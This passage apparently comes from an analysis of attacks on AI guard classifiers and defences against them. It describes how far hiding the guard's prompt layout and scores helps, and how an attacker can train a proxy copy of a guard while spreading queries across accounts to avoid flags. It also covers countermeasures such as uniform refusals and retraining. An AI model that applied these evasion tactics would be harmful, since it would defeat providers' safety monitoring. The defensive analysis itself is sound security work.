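How much secrecy helps depends on what the attacker needs to know. In Kanwat's tests, hiding the exact question that a developer asks the guard gave almost no protection. An attacker who made five wrong guesses at the question still got every request past Shieldstral. The guess only had to sound like a question about safety, whereas one on an unrelated subject worked 9% of the time.

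Hiding the layout reduced the attack's success much more. On Qwen3Guard, the success rate was at most 18% with a generic layout and 82% with one fitted to the guard. On gpt-oss-safeguard, the rates were 2–13% and 72%. The developers of both guards have published their layouts. If a provider used its own private layout, an attacker would have to guess it, though repeated trials might eventually reveal enough for the attack to work.

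A private guard that returns only a verdict also gives the attacker no score to improve. The search that beat the retrained Shieldstral relied on small changes in the guard's score. UK AISI showed that black-box searches can work without a score, but they need far more queries and trigger a great many flags.

An attacker can get around much of this by imitating the guard. They send the guard a varied set of texts, record which ones it blocks, and train their own classifier to make the same decisions, which gives them a copy with white-box access. DualBreach, which McKenzie and colleagues compare with STACK, uses a trained proxy.

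Imitation would probably be harder to notice than a search on the target. If a useful copy needs 10,000 labelled texts and the guard blocks half of them, collecting them would produce 5,000 flags, compared with 330,000 for the earlier example of a boundary search, which was also blocked half the time. If the provider closes accounts after ten flags, the attacker needs 500 accounts instead of 33,000. The texts would also be varied, so the provider could not detect the attack by looking for long runs of near-identical requests. The 10,000 figure is an assumption, and a complicated policy might take many more examples to learn.

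Even a copy that agrees with the guard on 95% of ordinary texts could be a poor proxy, because it might rely on different features, and a string that exploits those features would then fail on the real guard. The attacker can reduce this risk by including attacked texts in the training set and occasionally checking promising strings on the target. STACK reached a 33% success rate with a proxy that had learned nothing from the target, so even a mediocre copy could be an improvement.

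Making all refusals look alike should make the guard harder to copy, as well as hindering STACK's layer-by-layer search. If the attacker cannot tell whether the guard or the protected model refused, a refusal is not a reliable label for training the copy. The attacker learns very little when an openly harmful request is refused, because the protected model would probably have refused it anyway. A separate moderation service would undo this protection, because it would return the guard's own verdict on any text. This is another reason not to offer one.

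A provider can also retrain its guard regularly, so that copies of it and the attack strings developed on those copies go out of date. How quickly that happens would depend on what changed. New training data might shift the guard's decision boundary enough to block a string that only just worked, but it would not help against a code that the guard still could not decode.
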